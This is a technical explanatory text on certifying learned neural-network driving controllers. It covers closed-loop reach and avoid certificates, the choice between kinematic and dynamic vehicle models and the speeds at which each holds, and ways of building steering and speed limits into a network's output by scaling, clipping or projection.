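# Certifying learned driving controllers trained on a known vehicle model

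## What is certified, and what a certificate has to state

A learned driving controller is a function, usually a small neural network, that takes in a few numbers about where a car is and where it should go, and returns a steering angle and a speed. Engineers can train such a network entirely in simulation, using equations that describe how the car moves. Because they know the equations, they can check or prove some things about the finished network, such as that it completes a given parking manoeuvre or keeps its distance from the car ahead for the next five seconds. A certificate is a checkable statement of this kind, and it holds only for the network and equations it specifies.

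### The closed loop

Plessen (2017), in *Automating Vehicles by Deep Reinforcement Learning using Task Separation with Hill Climbing*, presents the controller and car as a loop. A filter turns the sensor measurements and the chosen route into a short list of numbers, the feature vector. The network turns this vector into a command for steering and speed. The car moves, the sensors measure again, and the loop repeats at a fixed interval, the sampling time. In one of Plessen's parking experiments, the sampling time is 0.01 s and the feature vector has five entries: the remaining distance in each of two directions, the remaining turn, the difference from the desired speed, and the network's last steering output.

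In simulation the vehicle model takes the place of the car. Its state is the list of numbers it needs to work out what happens next, in the simplest case two position coordinates and a heading. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the whole loop in one line:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t))

Here x_t is the state at step t, π is the controller and f is the vehicle model. A driving certificate applies to the closed loop, in which the controller and the model each feed the other. A bound on the network's output for a given input is not enough to determine where the car will be 500 steps later, because each command changes the network's next input. The formula does not include the filter, so if the filter's position estimate is wrong, the certificate holds for the estimated position rather than the car's actual one.

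### Why train offline

The usual alternative is model predictive control (MPC), which uses the same kind of vehicle model but computes each command while the vehicle is driving. At each sampling instant, the computer solves an optimisation problem that starts from the current state and keeps states and commands within their limits (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*). It applies the first command of the solution, then solves the problem again at the next instant.

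That takes a lot of computation. Plessen (2018) points out in *Encoding Motion Primitives for Autonomous Vehicles* that a sampling time of 0.01 s with a look-ahead of 2 s already means 200 predicted steps. Designers often simplify the model so that the computation finishes in time, for example by leaving out the tyres. Offline training does most of the computation before the drive, so it can take hours and use as complicated a model as the designer wants. On the road, the computer only evaluates the network, which takes a few matrix products. The network in Plessen's parking experiment has 66 parameters, so one evaluation takes 56 multiplications by weights, some additions and ten calls to a standard function.

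Measured times mostly support this. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), 12 per cent of optimisation runs hit a 120 ms time limit, and 55 per cent hit a 30 ms limit.

A control loop has to allow for its slowest step, so the average solving time understates the problem. For a pendulum in *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (2026), MPC took 114 ms on average and 733 ms at worst, which limits it to 1.36 reliable updates a second. The network that imitates it took at most 1 ms on a graphics processor. On the small balancing robot in *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025), the on-board computer evaluates a network in under 0.3 ms, while a desktop processor takes several hundred milliseconds to solve the original problem.

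Online optimisation is sometimes fast enough. The racing controller in *Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control* (2026) solves its MPC problem in 1.60 ms on average, well within a 20 ms control cycle. When the problem is that small, speed alone is a weak reason to replace the optimiser with a network.

An MPC optimiser imposes the limits every time it solves the problem, whereas a network that replaces it has only learned behaviour that tends to respect them. Yu and colleagues note that such networks generally lack stability guarantees. A certificate can restore some of that assurance. Offline training also helps, because the network no longer changes once training ends and engineers can examine it for as long as they like before anyone drives the car.

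### Five blanks

Every certificate for such a loop has the same form: *for this controller, running with this vehicle model, from each of these starting states, this property holds for this length of time.* *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines the problem with eleven entries, which all fit into these five parts. The controller entries are the network, the size of its output, the matrix that feeds its output into the vehicle's equations, and the time step. The vehicle model entries are the equations, the number of state variables, and the disturbances the equations allow. The remaining entries are the set of starting states, the number of steps T, which gives the length of time, and a goal set G and an unsafe set A, which define the property.

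They build two properties from these. X_t(x) is the set of states the loop can be in after t steps from x. It is a set because disturbances can push the car to slightly different places.

- Reach: for every starting state x there is some t ≤ T with X_t(x) inside G.
- Avoid: for every starting state x and every t ≤ T, X_t(x) has no point in common with A.

Two car problems from a yearly competition of verification tools show how the blanks are filled in. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes them as follows. Lengths below are in metres and angles in radians.

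| Blank | Driving to a goal | Following another car |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | One hidden layer of 500 neurons, new command every 0.2 s | Five layers of 20 neurons, new command every 0.1 s |
| Vehicle model | A point with heading and speed, and a tiny bounded error in its acceleration | Two cars in a line with air drag; the one in front brakes |
| Starting states | x from 9.5 to 9.55, y from −4.5 to −4.45, heading 2.1 to 2.11, speed 1.5 to 1.51 | Front car at 90 to 110 with speed 32 to 32.2, own car at 10 to 11 with speed 30 to 30.2 |
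| Property | Enters a small box around the origin, nearly straight and nearly stopped | Gap never falls below 10 plus 1.4 times own speed |
| Length of time | Within 10 s | 5 s |

CORA, a verification tool from the Technical University of Munich, proved the first claim in 8 seconds and the second in 3. The starting states for the first claim cover a patch of ground 5 cm by 5 cm.

A parking turn shows how much each blank in the claim matters. In Plessen's experiment, the car starts at rest and must end up on the same spot with a different heading, to within 0.25 m in position, 1° in heading and 5 km/h in speed. For a quarter turn with a time limit of, say, 30 s, the claim reads: this network, driving a kinematic model (pure geometry, no sliding) with axles 3.5 m apart, starting at rest at the origin with heading 0°, returns to the origin with heading 90°, within those tolerances, in at most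 30 s.

A certificate no longer applies once the network is retrained, because training starts from random weights and produces a different function. Running the old network at a different sampling time also changes the control loop, because the command stays fixed between samples. At 30 m/s, a car travels 3 m during a 0.1 s interval. One tool in the competition, immrax, cannot represent a command held between samples and models the network as reacting continuously, so its proofs are about a slightly different controller from CORA's.

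If the axles are 2.69 m apart, as in Plessen's 2018 model, the car turns 30 per cent faster at the same speed and steering angle, so the old sequence of commands would end at the wrong heading. The network may correct for this, since it receives the remaining turn as an input at every step, but the original claim does not guarantee that it will. Allowing the car to start anywhere up to 10 cm to either side of the origin changes the claim in a different way, by extending it from one trajectory to infinitely many.

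In Plessen's training, a task counts as solved as soon as the car is within tolerance, a rule that also allows for goals the car should pass at speed. A car rolling at just under 5 km/h can cross the half-metre circle around the parking spot in under 0.4 s and leave on the other side. Reaching the spot and staying on it therefore need separate certificates. For the second, the length of time matters, because staying for ten seconds is a much weaker claim than staying for good.

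### Five kinds of evidence

Filling in the blanks makes a claim precise. It does not make it true, and the evidence behind certificates varies widely in strength.

The check that needs the least computation is a simulated run, which starts the model in one state, runs the control loop and records where the car ends up. It covers only that starting state, and even there the simulator rounds numbers and approximates the motion between steps. Sasaki and colleagues explain that "simulations are not sound", so when CORA finds a run that violates the property, it recomputes the run with sets before reporting a counterexample.

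A checked list of runs contains one checked run for each entry on a stated list, such as Plessen's 181 target headings from 0° to 180° in steps of one degree. If neither the controller nor the model involves chance, each run comes out the same every time, so one run per entry settles the result for the listed targets, but not for targets between them, such as 45.5°.

To get a statistical bound, a tester runs the controller from starting states drawn at random from a stated distribution, counts the failures and computes an upper bound on the probability of failure, with a confidence level. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) explains that a confidence level of 99.9 per cent means that if the whole test were repeated many times, the bound would be correct in at least 99.9 per cent of the repetitions. At that level, the paper's method gives a bound of about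 0.7 per cent for 1,000 runs without a failure. Hoeffding's inequality, which is looser, gives 5.9 per cent for the same runs.

Neither figure applies to any particular starting state. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) applies Hoeffding's inequality to a neural controller, using starting states drawn separately from training, and its bounds concern averages over the distribution of those states. The car can therefore meet such a bound and still fail every time from a small region of starting states. A proof can also rely on an assumption that is checked statistically. Yu and colleagues prove that their network satisfies its constraints and stabilises the system, provided its commands stay within a fixed distance of the optimiser's. They test this condition by sampling, so although the theorem is exact, the guarantee for the actual network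 is only as certain as the sampling.

A finite-time proof over a set of states covers every starting state in that set. The tool computes, step by step, a set guaranteed to contain every state the closed loop can reach, and checks the property on that set. CORA's two car results are proofs of this kind. Such tools can also return "unknown" when their bounds are too loose or time runs out, leaving the claim undecided.

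The standard way to prove that the car converges to the target is to find a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The proof must show that V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every state x except the target in a region that the car cannot leave. Because the car stays in the region, checking one step from every state there covers all later steps, which would be impossible to check one by one over unlimited time.

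### Plessen's claim

In the 2017 paper, Plessen proposes certifying what a controller has learned by stating the vehicle model used in training and listing the encoded tasks, each a short manoeuvre (a motion primitive) with its feature vectors. Plessen repeats the proposal in the 2018 paper and contrasts it with networks that steer from camera images, for which Plessen thinks an equivalent certificate is much harder because images have so many dimensions. The contrast is fair, because a computer can work through the 100,000 points in a grid of ten values for each of five features, but not through every combination of pixel values in a camera image.

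The statement specifies the vehicle model, and the tasks supply the starting states and, with their tolerances, the property to be certified. A full certificate would also have to specify the exact network, its sampling time, and the longest time a manoeuvre may take. With those added, the statement would amount to a list of checked runs.

Some popular learning methods produce controllers that draw each command at random. Such a controller can be certified if one switches off the randomness and always uses the average command, although Plessen also holds that no such certificate is possible for these methods. Plessen concedes that the switch can be made, but with "another approximation step". The result is an ordinary deterministic network, which one can check against a list like any other. Verification does not depend on how a network was trained. For example, CORA verified a navigation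 task for a small robot whose controller came from standard reinforcement learning, that is, learning by trial and reward.

Tasks that fall between those on the training list are harder to certify. Plessen expects a network trained on a dense grid of tasks with small tolerances to interpolate "naturally", producing suitable commands for goals that were not in its training set. This is quite plausible for a smooth network with a few dozen parameters, but stating the model and the tasks does not establish it. The 2018 paper sets aside scenarios outside the training list and mismatches between model and car, and leaves closed-loop evaluation to future work. The next sections examine how much Plessen's statement supports, beginning with the vehicle model.

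## Choosing the vehicle model and stating where it holds

Candidate vehicle models range from three equations with one constant to sixteen equations with sixteen constants. The choice of model also determines the speeds and road surfaces for which the certificate can hold.

### The kinematic model

The kinematic model treats the car as a bicycle, with one wheel replacing the two front wheels and one replacing the two rear wheels. It assumes that neither wheel slides sideways. The state is the position (x, y) of the middle of the rear axle and the heading ψ, the direction the car points. The commands are the speed v and the steering angle δ between the front wheel and the car's body. The only constant is the wheelbase L, the distance between the axles.

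The rear wheel rolls where the car points, so the rear axle moves at speed v in the direction ψ. The front wheel sits a distance L further forward. Seen from the car, it moves forward at v and sideways at Lψ', where the prime marks a rate of change. It can only roll along its own direction, so the ratio of the two speeds, Lψ'/v, must equal tan δ. This gives the whole model:

x' = v cos ψ,  y' = v sin ψ,  ψ' = (v/L) tan δ

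At a fixed steering angle δ, the modelled car drives in a circle of radius L/tan δ, where L is the wheelbase. For L = 2.69 m and δ = 10°, the radius is 15.3 m at both walking pace and 100 km/h, although no real car turns that tightly at 100 km/h.

These equations are exact only for the middle of the rear axle. Plessen's 2017 paper applies them to the centre of gravity, which moves at an angle to the heading whenever the car steers. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (Polack, Altché and colleagues, 2018) includes that angle, β = arctan((l_r/L) tan δ), where l_r is the distance from the rear axle to the centre of gravity. In Plessen's 2018 car, l_r is 1.59 m. A quarter turn that returns the rear axle to its starting position leaves the centre of gravity 2.25 m from where it started, nine times the 0.25 m tolerance of the parking claim. A certificate therefore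 has to specify the point on the car whose position it bounds.

### Sideways motion and tyre forces

A rubber tyre produces sideways force only when it travels at a small angle to the direction it points in, the slip angle α. So every car slides a little in every bend. The single-track dynamic model keeps the two wheels of the bicycle and adds two state variables for this, the sideways velocity v_y and the yaw rate ω, which is the speed at which the heading turns. With forward velocity v_x, mass m, yaw inertia I_z (the car's resistance to changes in its yaw rate), and distances l_f and l_r from the centre of gravity to the axles, the new equations are:

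v_y' = (F_f cos δ + F_r)/m − v_x ω

ω' = (l_f F_f cos δ − l_r F_r)/I_z

F_f and F_r are the sideways forces at the front and rear axles. In the linear tyre model each force is the slip angle times a constant C, the cornering stiffness. The slip angles follow from the motion:

α_f = δ − arctan((v_y + l_f ω)/v_x),  α_r = −arctan((v_y − l_r ω)/v_x)

Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models*, measured these constants on a 2011 Nissan Leaf. The front axle's stiffness was 70,000 newtons per radian (about 1,200 newtons per degree of slip), and the rear axle's was 106,000 newtons per radian.

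Suppose this car drives a circle of 23 m radius at 35 km/h, with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². Geometry alone gives a steering angle of 6.7°. The linear formula gives slip angles of 2.9° at the front tyres and 1.5° at the rear, and the driver has to add the 1.4° difference, for a total of about 8.1°. Given 8.1°, the kinematic model predicts a circle of 19 m radius instead of 23 m. Engineers call this tendency to run wide understeer. The linear model has a limited range too, because Aertssen and colleagues fitted their straight line only up to a slip angle of 2°, which the front tyres in this example already exceed.

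Real tyre force stops growing. The usual description is Pacejka's "magic formula", which in the simplified form used by Plessen (2018) reads

F = F_z · D sin(C arctan(B s))

where F_z is the load on the tyre and s is the slip, roughly the tangent of the slip angle when the car neither brakes nor accelerates. Plessen sets B = 7, C = 1.6 (a shape constant here, unrelated to the stiffness above) and D = 1. With these values the force peaks at a slip of 0.21, or about 12°, where it equals the load. Beyond the peak, more slip gives less force. At the peak the straight line with the same starting slope gives 2.4 times the true value, so a controller trained on linear tyres can learn to rely on grip that does not exist. D plays the part of the friction coefficient μ, the ratio of the largest tyre force to the load, and D = 1 describes a good dry road.

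Plessen's full model has 16 state variables. Six describe position, heading, the two velocities and the yaw rate. The others are the body's roll and pitch with their rates, its height and vertical speed, and the spin of each of the four wheels. Load can shift between wheels when the car brakes or leans, which changes the grip of each tyre. The tyre formula combines slip along the tyre with slip across it, so a braking tyre has less force left for cornering. The second command is a torque, whereas in the kinematic model it is a speed. A network trained on the kinematic model therefore needs a lower controller to turn the commanded speed into torque, and a certificate for that network depends on the lower controller delivering that speed.

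More detail does not help at parking speed, because the slip angle formulas divide by the forward speed and break down when the car stands still. Aertssen and colleagues use 3 m/s in the denominator whenever the true speed is lower. Plessen's code resets a car that is nearly at rest to 1 km/h as soon as it receives a command to drive off. This reset is harmless for training, but it makes the state jump, and many proof methods require the state to change smoothly. A certificate for parking on this model would have to include the jump.

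### What the richer model costs

Plessen trained controllers on both models with the same 125 tasks and the same six features, on one graphics processor. The tasks were changes of speed along a straight line, from 25 starting speeds between 0 and 120 km/h. Training took 52.4 s on the kinematic model and 379.1 s on the 16-state dynamic model, about seven times as long, because each simulated step takes more computation. On both models, all ten restarts solved every task. With five features, leaving out the previous steering command, the best network solved 118 tasks on the kinematic model and 79 on the dynamic model, so the dynamic model was also harder to learn from. The comparison does not cover cornering, because none of the tasks included a turn.

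Proofs are a larger obstacle to using the richer model than the six minutes of training. A grid with ten values for each state variable has 1,000 points for the kinematic model and 10^16 for Plessen's 16-state model.

Qin, Weng and Gao (2022), in *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, applied the same proof method to path-following networks on a kinematic model and on a single-track model with linear tyres. They trained a second network as a barrier function, a function of the state whose zero level no trajectory can cross from the safe side, and checked that boundary cell by cell. They certified 99 per cent of the boundary on the kinematic model after 50 rounds of retraining, which took about 51 minutes, but only 86 per cent on the single-track model after 440 rounds, which took more than six hours. To reach 86 per cent, they had to describe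 the boundary with only two of the five state variables.

The 99 per cent result also has a weakness, because the simulated car drove at 30 m/s. By the threshold discussed below, a kinematic model holds at that speed only in bends with a radius above 183 m. Qin and colleagues themselves say the model is usable only at low speed.

An intermediate model may be the best choice for faster driving. *Model Validity in Observers* (Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle, 2025) compared four dynamic models with data from 45 minutes of driving in an Audi A6, some of it at the limit of grip. A single-track model with Pacejka tyres predicted the car's velocities about as well as a four-wheel model with the same tyres. Replacing linear tyres with Pacejka tyres made much more difference than adding wheels. This single-track model has six state variables, so it removes ten dimensions from the proof while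 keeping the nonlinear tyre behaviour that matters most in fast bends.

An engineer can, for example, train a controller on a 16-state vehicle model and prove a property of that controller on a three-state model, as long as the certificate names the model used in the proof and allows for the difference between that model and the car.

### Where the kinematic model holds

In 2017, Polack and colleagues simulated a detailed car model with nine degrees of freedom driving in circles of different sizes, and compared the steering angle it needed with the angle given by geometry alone. They concluded that the kinematic model is valid only at low lateral acceleration, which should stay below 0.5 μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. Lateral acceleration is the sideways acceleration the tyres must supply, equal to v²/R at speed v on a circle of radius R.

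With Plessen's tyre constants, half the peak force seems a sensible limit for the straight-line approximation. At that force the tyre slips by about 2.8° and the approximation is only 9 per cent too high, but the error grows quickly beyond it.

Still, the number comes from a simulation, and Polack and colleagues set μ = 1 in their 2018 tests and left slippery roads for later work. Measurements on real cars suggest that the kinematic model becomes inaccurate well before the threshold. For their 2015 paper *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues drove a Hyundai Azera round a winding track at up to 17 m/s. They started each model from a measured state, fed it the recorded commands and compared its predicted position with the car's. After 0.4 s the kinematic and linear-tyre models were almost equally accurate. After 0.8 s the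 average error was 0.40 m for the kinematic model and 0.27 m for the linear-tyre model.

An MPC controller using the kinematic model then steered the car along a wavy line. The car's average distance from the line was 0.41 m at 10 m/s and 1.08 m at 15 m/s. At 15 m/s, the lateral acceleration at the crests of the line is 0.36 g, well within the half-friction limit on a dry road. Factors other than the model contribute to such an error, but an engineer who needs to keep the car within half a metre of the line could not rely on that limit here.

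Aertssen and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the newest comparison. They predicted the Nissan's position over 5 s in seven driving tests, with cornering at up to about 6 m/s². In bends, the kinematic model's average error was roughly three times that of either dynamic model. The two dynamic models, linear and Pacejka, did about equally well.

Dynamic models, too, start to lose accuracy at roughly half of g. Bou Ghosn and colleagues found that all four of their models had larger errors on a drive that peaked at 4.9 m/s² than on one that peaked at 4.1. With linear tyres, the average error in sideways velocity nearly doubled, from 0.020 to 0.038 m/s per 0.02 s step. Earlier authors they cite trusted the linear-tyre model up to 0.4 g or only up to 0.2 g. These limits can differ because each depends on how much error its user will accept.

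With the threshold of 0.5 μg, the range of the kinematic model takes one line of arithmetic. Lateral acceleration in this model is v² tan δ / L, so the model holds up to

v = √(0.5 μ g L / tan δ)

For L = 2.69 m and δ = 10° on a dry road, this is √(0.5 × 9.81 × 2.69 / 0.176) = 8.65 m/s, or 31 km/h. On a slippery road with μ = 0.3 it falls to 17 km/h. The same formula gives the other rows.

| Steering angle | Radius of the circle | Holds up to, dry road (μ = 1) | Holds up to, slippery road (μ = 0.3) |
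|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 77 m | 70 km/h | 38 km/h |
| 5° | 31 m | 44 km/h | 24 km/h |
| 10° | 15 m | 31 km/h | 17 km/h |
| 20° | 7.4 m | 22 km/h | 12 km/h |
| 40° | 3.2 m | 14 km/h | 8 km/h |

Parking on a dry road is well within the range, even at full lock (40° in Plessen's car). A stricter user can halve the threshold, which lowers the speeds by 29 per cent, for instance from 31 to 22 km/h at 10°.

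The certificate should include the range where the model holds, either as a condition or as part of what is proved. A condition, such as requiring that lateral acceleration stay below 0.5 μg, is weaker because someone then has to monitor it on every drive. It is better to prove that the vehicle stays within the range, by adding all combinations of speed and steering angle beyond the limit to the unsafe set. The parking claim would then also state that v² |tan δ| / L never exceeds 0.5 μg, for μ of at least 0.3. Anyone can check this on the model itself, since both v and δ appear in it.

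Polack and colleagues use the limit similarly, to set a maximum steering angle for each speed. Their optimiser penalises plans that exceed this angle but does not forbid them, so it can still produce invalid plans.

Braking needs a separate limit, because Polack and colleagues derived their cornering limit from driving in steady circles. Plessen's car can stop from 100 km/h in 3.8 s, a deceleration of 7.3 m/s². Braking that hard while at the cornering limit would use 90 per cent of the friction available on a dry road, which is far outside the conditions they studied.

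### Mass, friction and delay as intervals

Nobody knows the road friction ahead exactly, and the vehicle's mass changes with its passengers. A certificate can allow for this by giving an interval instead of a single value for each parameter. The claim then has to hold for every value in the interval, and a tool that computes reachable sets has to include the motions for all of them.

Mass does not appear in the kinematic model, and friction affects only the range where the model is valid. If μ can be anywhere between 0.3 and 1, the lowest value sets that range, so at a steering angle of 10° the model holds only up to 17 km/h, even on a dry day. In the dynamic model, both mass and friction enter the equations. Adding 300 kg of passengers and luggage to the Nissan, with its balance and tyre stiffness unchanged, increases the extra steering it needs on the 23 m circle from 1.4° to 1.7°.

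The certificate should also state whether a parameter may change during the drive. Mass stays constant, but friction can drop on a wet patch halfway through a bend. Letting friction vary at every step covers that case and makes the computed sets larger.

Delay takes more work to model, because the car is still carrying out old commands. An exact treatment adds those commands to the state. At a sampling time of 0.01 s, a delay of 0.1 s adds ten past values of each of the two commands, which raises the number of state variables from three to 23. A simpler treatment uses the limit on how fast the steering can move. In Plessen's car that limit is 20° per second, so after a delay of at most 0.1 s the true steering angle is within 2° of the commanded one. The proof can then use δ ± 2° and keep its three state variables. This margin is wide, though, since at 12° the car turns 21 per cent faster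 than at 10°.

Some constants are hard to measure accurately even in a workshop. *Implementation and evaluation of a prediction algorithm for an autonomous vehicle*, a 2025 paper on a single-track dynamic model, reports weighing the vehicle, hanging it from two wires to find its yaw inertia from the swing, and estimating tyre stiffness by optical tracking, which it describes as inexact. The dynamic model's long-term predictions were 82.6 per cent more accurate than the kinematic model's. But each estimated constant adds its own uncertainty interval, while the kinematic model needs only lengths that can be taken with a tape measure.

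Plessen suggests another remedy, training the network on several settings of the constants. This probably makes the controller more robust, but it does not prove that the controller works for the values in between, and the same is true of the training tasks.

### How a wrong choice shows

A model that is too simple for the speed makes the car run wide. In Kong and colleagues' test at 15 m/s, the car always turned wider than the controller predicted. The simple kinematic model also allows manoeuvres that no car can perform. One of Plessen's harder tasks starts at 120 km/h with the wheels turned 20°. In that model, the lateral acceleration is 15 g and the simulated car still follows the circle. In the dynamic model, the car overshot sideways by up to 62 m as the trained controllers recovered from such starts.

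Engineers can avoid this with generous safety margins, but *A Simple Dynamic Model for Aggressive, Near-Limits Trajectory Planning* (2017) points out that the car then drives more cautiously than it needs to.

A richer model can also be the wrong choice. *Inertial Steering and Motion Prediction of Tracked Vehicles on Low-Adherence Surfaces* (2026) compares a kinematic and a dynamic model over 3.4 km on grass and 1.5 km on ice. The dynamic model predicted position better on ice, but the kinematic model predicted both position and heading better on grass at every horizon. The vehicles ran on tracks, so the numbers do not carry over to cars, but the pattern is still useful when choosing a model.

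*Vehicle Prediction Model for Enhanced MPC Path Tracking in Formula Student Driverless* (2026) reports that, on data from a driverless student racing car, a small learned correction cut the kinematic model's prediction error by 58 per cent, while switching to the plain dynamic model cut it by 45 per cent. A more flexible correction raised the error by 24 per cent. Anyone who certifies a controller on a corrected model has to include the correction in the stated equations.

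A wrong model can also predict well. Kong and colleagues found that the kinematic model was more accurate with a coarser time step, with an error after 0.8 s of 0.33 m at 200 ms steps and 0.40 m at 100 ms. Discretization error from the longer steps widened the simulated turns, which partly offset the model's failure to account for the real car's understeer. On a car that oversteers, turning more tightly than geometry predicts, the two errors would add up. The certificate should therefore include the time step as part of the vehicle model.

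None of these symptoms appears while the engineer is working on the proof. The network is trained and checked on the same model, so if the equations leave out sliding, the controller passes every test without having to handle a slide. Only a comparison with a better model or a real car reveals the mistake.

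## Building steering and speed limits into the controller

A car's steering can turn the front wheels only so far and so fast, and its drive and brakes have similar limits. Engineers can build a controller that never sends a command beyond these limits, whatever the network has learned. The proof of this takes two lines and uses no tyre or road data, so modelling errors like those in the previous section do not affect it. However, it covers only the commands the controller sends.

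### From tanh to a steering angle

The last layer of Plessen's 2017 network applies tanh, an S-shaped function whose values lie between −1 and 1. Call its output a. Stretching a over the whole steering range, −40° to 40° in Plessen's 2018 car, would let the command jump by 80° in one time step of 0.01 s, a rate of 8,000° per second. Plessen instead computes at every step which commands the actuator can follow, given the previous command u_prev:

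low = max(u_prev + r_min Δt, u_min)

high = min(u_prev + r_max Δt, u_max)

Here u_min and u_max are the lowest and highest commands, r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rates of change (r_min is negative), and Δt is the time step. An affine map, which multiplies and shifts, then carries a into this interval:

u = low + (high − low)(a + 1)/2

Suppose the steering can move at up to 30° per second in either direction. With a step of 0.01 s, the command changes by at most 0.3° per step. If the previous command was −20°, the next must lie between −20.3° and −19.7°, and a = 0.5 gives −19.85°.

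Speed works the same way, but its interval is lopsided because cars brake harder than they accelerate. The car in Plessen's 2018 paper needs 7.4 s to reach 100 km/h and 3.8 s to stop from there, so the speed command can fall by 0.26 km/h per step but rise by only 0.14 km/h. An output of 0 maps to the middle of the interval, which slows the car at 1.8 m/s². *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (Liao, Yu and Yang, 2026) avoids this by scaling the upward and downward sides separately, so that an output of 0 repeats the previous command.

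### The proof and its conditions

Because a lies between −1 and 1, (a + 1)/2 lies between 0 and 1, so u lies between low and high. Since low is never below u_min or u_prev + r_min Δt, and high is never above u_max or u_prev + r_max Δt, u stays within both the absolute and rate limits.

The argument holds only if low ≤ high. This is true whenever u_prev is within range, because u_prev then lies between low and high. The new command is also within range, so the same reasoning applies at the next step, and only the first command needs a separate check.

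This certificate holds for any network weights and for unlimited time, so it still holds after retraining. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated drone, using an added output layer that keeps the drone's acceleration commands within a safe set. Before any training, every flight without the layer hit a wall and no flight with it did, although none of the flights with the layer reached its goal.

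Mistakes in the code can still break the guarantee. If a fault sets the stored previous command to 45° when the limit is 40°, low becomes 44.7° and high becomes 40°. The formula then returns a value between them without warning, and that value can break both limits. The stored command must also be the one the actuator last received. If an emergency system overrides the controller and the stored value is not updated, the next command can jump. Running the same code every 0.005 s without changing Δt doubles the permitted steering rate to 60° per second.

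Limits that change during the drive can also leave the interval empty. Plessen narrows the permitted speeds near the goal during training. If the car is at 50 km/h when the upper limit drops to 45 km/h, braking to the new limit takes 19 steps. The physical rate limit has to take priority during those steps, as it does in Plessen's method.

Finally, the function as coded must stay between −1 and 1. Plessen's 2018 code approximates tanh with a continued fraction, and a short version of that fraction, x(15 + x²)/(15 + 6x²), exceeds 1 once x passes about 2.3. Rounding on the car's processor can cause much smaller violations. A final clip, which replaces any value outside the interval with the nearest endpoint, guards against both.

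Some network designs need their outputs clipped to the actuator limits. In 2018 Plessen also tested skip connections, which add multiples of the inputs to the output after the tanh, so the sum has no bound. Capping the sum or passing it through a second tanh did not speed up learning, so Plessen left it unbounded and applied the actuator limits afterwards. The plain network may still be the better choice. With four hidden units, it solved all 585 tasks after 3,725 s of training, compared with 15,803 s with skip connections. However, it succeeded in only two of ten restarts, while the network with skip connections succeeded in seven.

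### Scaling, clipping and projection

Clipping alone can also enforce the limits. The network then outputs a target angle anywhere in the full range, and clipping limits it to the angles the actuator can reach in that step. This gives each output a fixed meaning, such as "wheels straight". Under scaling, the output acts as a steering rate, so a constant error of 0.01 turns the wheels by 0.3° every second until the network corrects it.

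However, clipping loses fine control. With the 20° per second limit of Plessen's 2018 car, the command can move at most 0.2° either way per step. About 99.5 per cent of the 80° range lies outside that window and is clipped to one of its two ends.

In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in a driving simulator, using 10,000 recorded traffic scenes held out from training. They limited acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) to the extremes of human driving. Each controller chooses from a fixed number of commands, which the researchers either clipped to the permitted range or spread out across it.

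| Commands | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Clipped | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
| Scaled | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |

Scaling performed slightly better, but under tighter limits clipping led to fewer collisions, 2.12 against 2.27 per cent. The limits themselves had a much larger effect, more than tripling the collision rate. The unlimited controllers had avoided crashes with abrupt swerves that passengers would not accept. Physical limits should have a similar effect, so a simulator that leaves them out makes a controller look safer than it is.

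Separate intervals for steering and speed form a rectangle, but some limits apply to both commands together. Braking and cornering, for example, share the tyres' grip. A friction circle describes this limit as a_x² + a_y² ≤ (μg)², where a_x is the acceleration along the car, a_y is the acceleration across it, and μg is the largest total acceleration the road allows. A square around the circle permits accelerations up to 41 per cent above the limit at its corners, while the largest square inside the circle excludes 36 per cent of the permitted area.

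Rothenhäusler and colleagues face a similar problem, because lateral acceleration depends on both steering and speed. At each step they fit a large rectangle inside the permitted set and scale the controller's output to stay within it. The limits can still conflict, and jerk exceeded its bound by up to 0.26 per cent when the steering reached its end stop.

Projection replaces a forbidden pair of commands with the nearest permitted pair, so the controller can use the whole permitted set. If that set is a circle, this takes one division. An ellipse fits better when the braking and cornering limits differ, but it usually requires an iterative method. Findeisen and colleagues use a layer that starts at the centre of the ellipse and moves towards the nearest permitted pair, and they prove that every intermediate point stays inside the ellipse. They stop after ten steps, which makes the result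 less exact, but it is still always permitted.

More general methods can give weaker guarantees. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) can project onto many kinds of convex set, including boxes and cones. After a finite number of iterations, its output is close to the permitted set but not necessarily inside it, so a certificate needs a proven error margin or a final correction.

*CAffNet* (2026) proves that, for every input, the output satisfies limits written as linear inequalities, as long as a permitted output exists. These limits can depend on the input, as a rate limit depends on the previous command. An engineer could apply the method to tyre grip by replacing the friction circle with an inscribed octagon, which keeps 90 per cent of the circle's area.

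### Effects on training and later proofs

Clipping and projection both turn many network outputs into the same command, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing. Many learning methods adjust the weights by following the gradient, the direction in which the result improves fastest. If a small change in the output leaves the command unchanged, the gradient is zero in that direction. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that aliasing can stop learning altogether, and that controllers trained with random commands can have an average command outside the permitted range. Such a controller stays at the limit when the randomness is switched off.

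Scaling with tanh has a milder form of the problem, because tanh is almost flat for large inputs. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) found that learning slows badly there and that the network may not recover.

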